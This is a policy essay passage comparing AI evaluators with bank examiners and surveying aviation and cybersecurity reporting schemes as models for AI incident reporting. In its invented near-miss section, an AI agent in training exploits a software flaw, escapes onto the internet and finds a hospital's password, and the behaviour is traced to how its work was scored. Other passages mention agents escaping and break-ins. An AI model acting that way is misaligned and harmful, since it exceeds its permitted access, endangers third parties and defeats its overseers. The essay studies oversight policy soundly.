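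Unlike bank examiners, outside evaluators at AI companies have no power to act on what they find. If they discover that a promised safeguard does not exist, they can only tell the people their contract allows. An examiner at a national bank can question its officers under oath, and the examiner's agency can fine the bank, remove its executives or order it to stop a practice. In February 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo, whose staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. It lifted the limit in June 2025, after the bank had repaired its controls and outside reviewers had examined the repairs. The order was in effect a pause with conditions for ending it, and it bound Wells Fargo for more than seven years while its competitors grew.

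Even with these powers, examiners often act too late. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The bank's supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not done enough to make the bank fix them. The findings were confidential, so the public learned of them only after the bank failed.

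Examiners also grow close to the people they supervise. They share an office with the bank's staff, depend on them for information, and may hope to work there one day. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a report from David Beim, a finance professor, which found that its supervisors had been too deferential to banks before the financial crisis. Carmen Segarra, one of its examiners at Goldman Sachs, lost her job in 2012 and later released secret recordings of meetings in which colleagues seemed reluctant to confront the bank. She said she was fired for refusing to soften a finding. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

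Placing more examiners inside a company doesn't solve the problem. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in the bank's London office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the agency had failed to follow up on warning signs.

Bank regulators now rotate the examiners who lead these teams, and federal law makes senior examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they recently supervised. AI evaluators would need similar rules, probably stricter ones, because the field is small and people move between organizations. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and a developer can usually pay more than a nonprofit. But an evaluator may need months to learn a company's code well enough to spot a disguised training run, so rotation could make such runs easier to hide.

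### What a company still has to fear

For a developer worried about leaks, letting a few people read its records on its own premises is much safer than publishing them, and probably safer than sending copies to several governments. Some risk remains, especially if one organisation works inside two rivals. An evaluator who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI would carry ideas along even without taking any documents. A careless remark about one company's progress could also reveal to the leading developer that a rival is close, which is the harm Armstrong and colleagues describe. Separate teams for each company would reduce both risks.

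Evaluators do more for verification, provided they can see the chips and publish on time. But verification matters only if someone will act on the result. In the invented game, proof that B has paused does not persuade A to pause, because A still does better by continuing. A pauses only if it expects B to learn quickly that A is cheating and resume training. The plaintiffs in *Buist* say the companies already have a similar arrangement, and they could readily use an evaluator's regular bulletins as evidence. If a law required the pause, the evaluator could report to a regulator instead, which would mostly remove this difficulty.

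The accord does nothing to make rivals wait, so a company that pauses for six weeks loses just as much of its lead with outside evaluators watching as it would without them. A developer that pauses alone gains some credibility if it can prove the pause, perhaps with regulators or job candidates.

Outside evaluators could increase a developer's liability. If a company ignored an evaluator's warning and someone was harmed, the plaintiff would have strong evidence: a dated document in which a credible outsider had told the company what was wrong. A developer that shows a private evaluator its lawyers' advice may also lose legal privilege over that advice, whereas a bank keeps privilege when it shares such advice with its supervisor. A company that had acted on every warning could use the same record to show a court that it took reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that complying with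 safety rules should not give companies immunity, and adds that liability alone gives them the wrong incentives.

Congress could extend the protection banks have for privileged documents to those AI developers share with evaluators, without giving developers any immunity for harm. Victims could still sue and demand the underlying facts, but a company's lawyers would have one less reason to deny evaluators access.

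## Protected reporting in aviation and cybersecurity

American law protects pilots who report mistakes and companies that share details of cyberattacks, much as it protects what banks tell their examiners. The rules mainly protect individuals in aviation and companies in cybersecurity. An AI developer may need both kinds of protection, because the engineer who knows what went wrong and the lawyers who decide what to disclose fear different consequences.

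### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

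The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded in 1975 with a voluntary reporting programme. It soon decided that people would report more if the reports went to the space agency NASA, which cannot punish pilots. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. NASA runs it, the FAA helps pay for it, and its analysts may not also work for the FAA or an airline.

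Anyone can file a report with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), including pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants. The reporter's name goes on a strip at the top of the form. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing, removes anything else that could identify the people involved, and destroys the original report.

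The reporter gets two kinds of protection, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. The FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in another way, for example from radar, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
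- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years; and
- the person filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs 500 feet too high, and a controller notices. A pilot with a clean record who files a report within 10 days will keep flying, even if the FAA proves the violation. The FAA could suspend the pilot's licence if the report is late or the pilot ignored the instruction on purpose.

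Confidentiality also has exceptions. NASA leaves the names in when it sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. The system therefore protects people who report hazards and near misses, but not people who report a crash.

### Has it made flying safer?

ASRS received about 400 reports a month early on and 8,846 in February 2026. Over 50 years it has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. It can't order anyone to fix a problem, but others often make fixes after an alert. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same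 holding pattern and set out to correct them.

NASA also says ASRS had considerable input into the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars crews from non-essential tasks and conversation during critical phases of flight. But it concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". Aircraft, training and collision-warning equipment all improved over the same half-century, so it is impossible to tell from the fall in crashes how much reporting contributed. There is good evidence that protected people report hazards and that organisations fix some of them, but no reliable estimate of the lives saved.

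The number of reports is also a poor measure of how often things go wrong. It fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. A rise can mean that pilots trust the system more. The FAA warns that nobody verifies most reports, that many incidents go unreported, and that the data should not generally be used to determine trends. The waiver probably skews the data too. According to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), pilots often file to qualify for it. So NASA is probably more likely to hear of an error that could put someone's licence at risk than of a hazard that was nobody's fault.

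### Two protections for companies

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers signs of a cyberattack, such as a malicious web address or a newly discovered software flaw, and methods of defence. Companies can share these with the government or each other, after removing personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. Before the act, company lawyers in almost every sector had advised against sharing, according to Lawfare.

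Congress created the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) programme in 2002 to protect non-public details about the security of essential services, such as a weak point in a power station's controls. Details qualify only if a company submits them voluntarily and asks for protection. An official who leaks protected details can go to prison for up to a year.

| | ASRS | 2015 act | PCII |
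|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals | Mostly companies | Mostly companies |
| Use by regulators | The FAA can't punish anyone on the basis of a report | Agencies can't use the information against a company's lawful activities, but can use it in writing cybersecurity rules | Agencies can't use it for regulation |
| Use in lawsuits | No specific bar, but NASA destroys the original | Nobody can sue a company for sharing as the act allows | Nobody can use a good-faith submission directly as evidence in a civil case |
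| Antitrust | No exemption | Exempt | No exemption |
| Public records requests | NASA publishes selected reports without names | Exempt | Exempt |

Neither cybersecurity law shields an organization from liability for the security failure behind a report. If a hospital shares the details of a break-in under the 2015 act, patients whose records were stolen can't sue it for sharing those details, but they can sue it for leaving the records unprotected. PCII protection also keeps the submission out of court, though the patients can still demand the hospital's own logs and question its staff.

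### Is the 2015 act still in force?

The act is in force in early December 2026, but it expires on December 11 unless Congress extends it. Its original ten-year term ended in September 2025. Congress let it lapse from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Companies could still share information during those gaps, but the act did not protect anything new they did.

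Most of the dispute over renewing the information-sharing law is about a separate issue, whether officials may press social media companies to restrict speech. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will support a long renewal only if Congress also bars that pressure, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Thirty-five business groups asked on November 1 for a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill. The House version contains one and the Senate version doesn't, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026).

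Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share information on attacks. He told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations that had not yet started. Such discouragement matters more for AI, where most of the sharing has yet to begin.

### How much did companies share?

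Official evaluations disagree about how well the act has worked. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, concluded that the act had "positively contributed" to sharing. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security counted what passed through the government's automated system and got a less flattering result, in DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

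| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Non-federal participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 252 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 129 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 117 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 71 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 87 |

The volume collapsed in 2022 because one federal participant stopped sharing. It recovered in 2024 because one cybersecurity company joined and supplied more than 8 million items. Neither change is strong evidence of how willing companies in general are to share, though the fall in participants is. The figures exclude information companies share directly with one another, which the act also protects. PCII also started slowly, and in 2006 the audit office urged the department to encourage wider use of it.

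The law firm Wiley's *CISA 2015 Reauthorization* lists several reasons for the low use of the 2015 act: companies still worried about liability, the act covered too narrow a range of information, agencies gave little back, and much of the shared information was of low value. Legal protection makes sharing less risky, but a company also needs some benefit from it. A pilot who reports to NASA gets a waiver, while a company that uploads a list of malicious addresses may get only more addresses in return.

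### Proposals for AI

Researchers and advocates have borrowed from both systems. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al., 2024) proposes that developers report safety information to trusted recipients in government and industry. It notes that the best-known public database of AI incidents holds more than 2,000 reports of harm from deployed systems but does not track near misses. In January 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, which proposes a voluntary federal hub modelled partly on ASRS, where reporters could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff.

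*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) recommends mandatory reporting by developers and voluntary reporting by users. It warns that companies under-report and suggests that safe harbours could help. In European aviation, a 2014 regulation already combines a duty to report with protection for the reporter, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends it as a model for the EU's AI Act.

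Other proposals concern what developers tell each other. In March 2026 Felstead suggested adding AI to the 2015 act or copying its antitrust exemption into a new law. The bill that four members of Congress introduced in July follows the 2015 act closely. Just Security notes that the bill would also require companies to limit the use of shared information for other purposes, to keep a warning about a rival's model from reaching the sales team.

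Daniel thinks the 2015 act's definitions could already cover much of what AI developers need to share, though he wants Congress to add threats such as distillation. According to Bureaucracy Times, the audit office reported on November 20, 2026 that experts see uncertainty over liability as a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools.

### An invented near miss

Suppose an AI agent in a training run exploits a flaw in a widely used program, escapes onto the internet and finds a hospital's password on a public website. An engineer had dismissed an alert an hour earlier as a false alarm. A colleague stops the agent before it uses the password. The developer later traces the behaviour to a change in how it scored the agent's work. The agent hurt nobody and did not hide what it was doing, so the three state reporting laws don't apply, and the developer has to decide whether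 to tell anyone.

| What a report would contain | What the developer or its staff fear | Protection that would help | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dismissed alert | The engineer loses their job | A waiver of penalties for honest mistakes | ASRS |
| An admission that monitoring failed | Plaintiffs use it as evidence | A bar on use in civil cases | PCII |
| The same admission | A regulator uses it to impose a fine | Limits on regulatory use | All three |
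| The software flaw, which rivals should also fix | An antitrust suit | An antitrust exemption | 2015 act |
| The change in scoring | Rivals obtain the training method through a records request | Exemption from public records laws | 2015 act, PCII |
| The lawyers' analysis | The company loses legal privilege | A clause that preserves privilege | 2015 act, PCII |

The developer could share the software flaw under the 2015 act today. It could perhaps submit the part about the hospital as PCII, because health care counts as critical infrastructure. But other developers would learn most from the change in scoring, which could be producing the same behaviour in their own models. Neither law covers that information well, because it concerns how a company trained its own product, and nobody was attacking the company.

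The aviation waiver is also hard to transfer to AI. The FAA can promise not to suspend a pilot's licence because it issues the licence. AI engineers don't need a licence, and the penalty they fear comes from their employer. Either a law would have to bar companies from punishing staff for honest reports, or each company would have to promise not to.

Protecting reports matters more for near misses than for break-ins because near misses rarely become public unless someone reports them. If a near miss has a 10% chance of becoming public and would then cost the developer $20 million, the expected cost of staying silent is $2 million. A developer that cares only about money will report voluntarily only if reporting costs less than that, which is unlikely while plaintiffs can use the report in court.

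Developers have to trust whoever receives their reports. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, has proposed an exchange for AI security findings called SAFE. CircleID's *SAFE for Whom* objects that SAFE lacks the kind of public intermediary that made ASRS work, one that neither regulates the industry nor competes in it. CAISI has the expertise, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls on Anthropic's models, so developers would want a firmer guarantee that their reports would stay with CAISI's testers.

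### Would immunity protect careless companies?

A developer that could escape liability by filing a report would have less reason to prevent the incident. Amodei opposes letting developers do this and thinks that complying with a safety law should not shield a company from liability. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also rejects the view that liability is enough without regulation.

This position rules out a safe harbour like the one in the Illinois bill, which would excuse a merely careless developer, but it allows rules that protect the report and not the conduct. Suppose the agent had used the password and shut down the hospital's computers. Under a rule like PCII's, a patient's lawyer couldn't use the developer's submission directly as evidence but could still get the training logs and question the engineer about the alert. The case would cost more to prove, but the developer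 would still be liable if it had been negligent. European aviation law similarly withdraws protection from people who act wilfully or show a severe disregard for an obvious risk.

Some writers want broader immunity. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that lawsuits could bring software innovation to a "dramatic halt", and points out that COVID vaccine makers and rocket operators received liability waivers. But the vaccine waiver came with a federal compensation programme for the injured, and the launch waiver came with compulsory insurance. If AI developers received a waiver with neither, victims would bear the loss.

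### Can a report from one of six companies be anonymous?

Airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 reports with ASRS in February 2026, so a reader is unlikely to guess who wrote one once the name is removed. But only about half a dozen American companies train frontier models. If an alert mentioned a hospital's password and a training run on more than 100,000 chips, journalists and engineers at those companies could probably guess which company it came from.

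*Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests replacing written accounts with categories broad enough that each contains several reports. With so few developers, those categories would have to be very broad. A category such as "an agent left its test environment" protects the company, but other developers couldn't learn from it that they should check how they score their agents. Anonymity can still protect an engineer, since thousands of people work at these companies. The companies need limits on how others may use a report, because those limits hold even when everyone knows which company filed it.

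### What the public can't see

Secrecy also makes it harder for voters, customers and lawmakers to judge whether a developer is safe. If all the break-ins of 2026 had been reported to a confidential system, Congress might have seen only a yearly count, and experience with ASRS suggests that such a count would be a poor measure of how often agents escape. A company could also report embarrassing information mainly to keep it secret.

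Aviation treats near misses and accidents differently. NASA keeps the names of people who report near misses secret, while the NTSB investigates accidents and publishes its findings. The NTSB's reports on causes can't be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so the public learns why an accident happened, but plaintiffs still have to prove their own case. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a similar proposal by the scholar Chatzipanagiotis for the EU to separate incident reporting from liability and set up independent investigative bodies.

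Under such a rule, the hypothetical near miss would stay confidential, while the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare website would lead to public investigations. Developers would therefore have a strong incentive to describe accidents as near misses. In aviation, NASA's analysts, not the pilots, decide which reports to pass to the NTSB. A reporting system for AI would likewise need someone other than the developers to make that decision.
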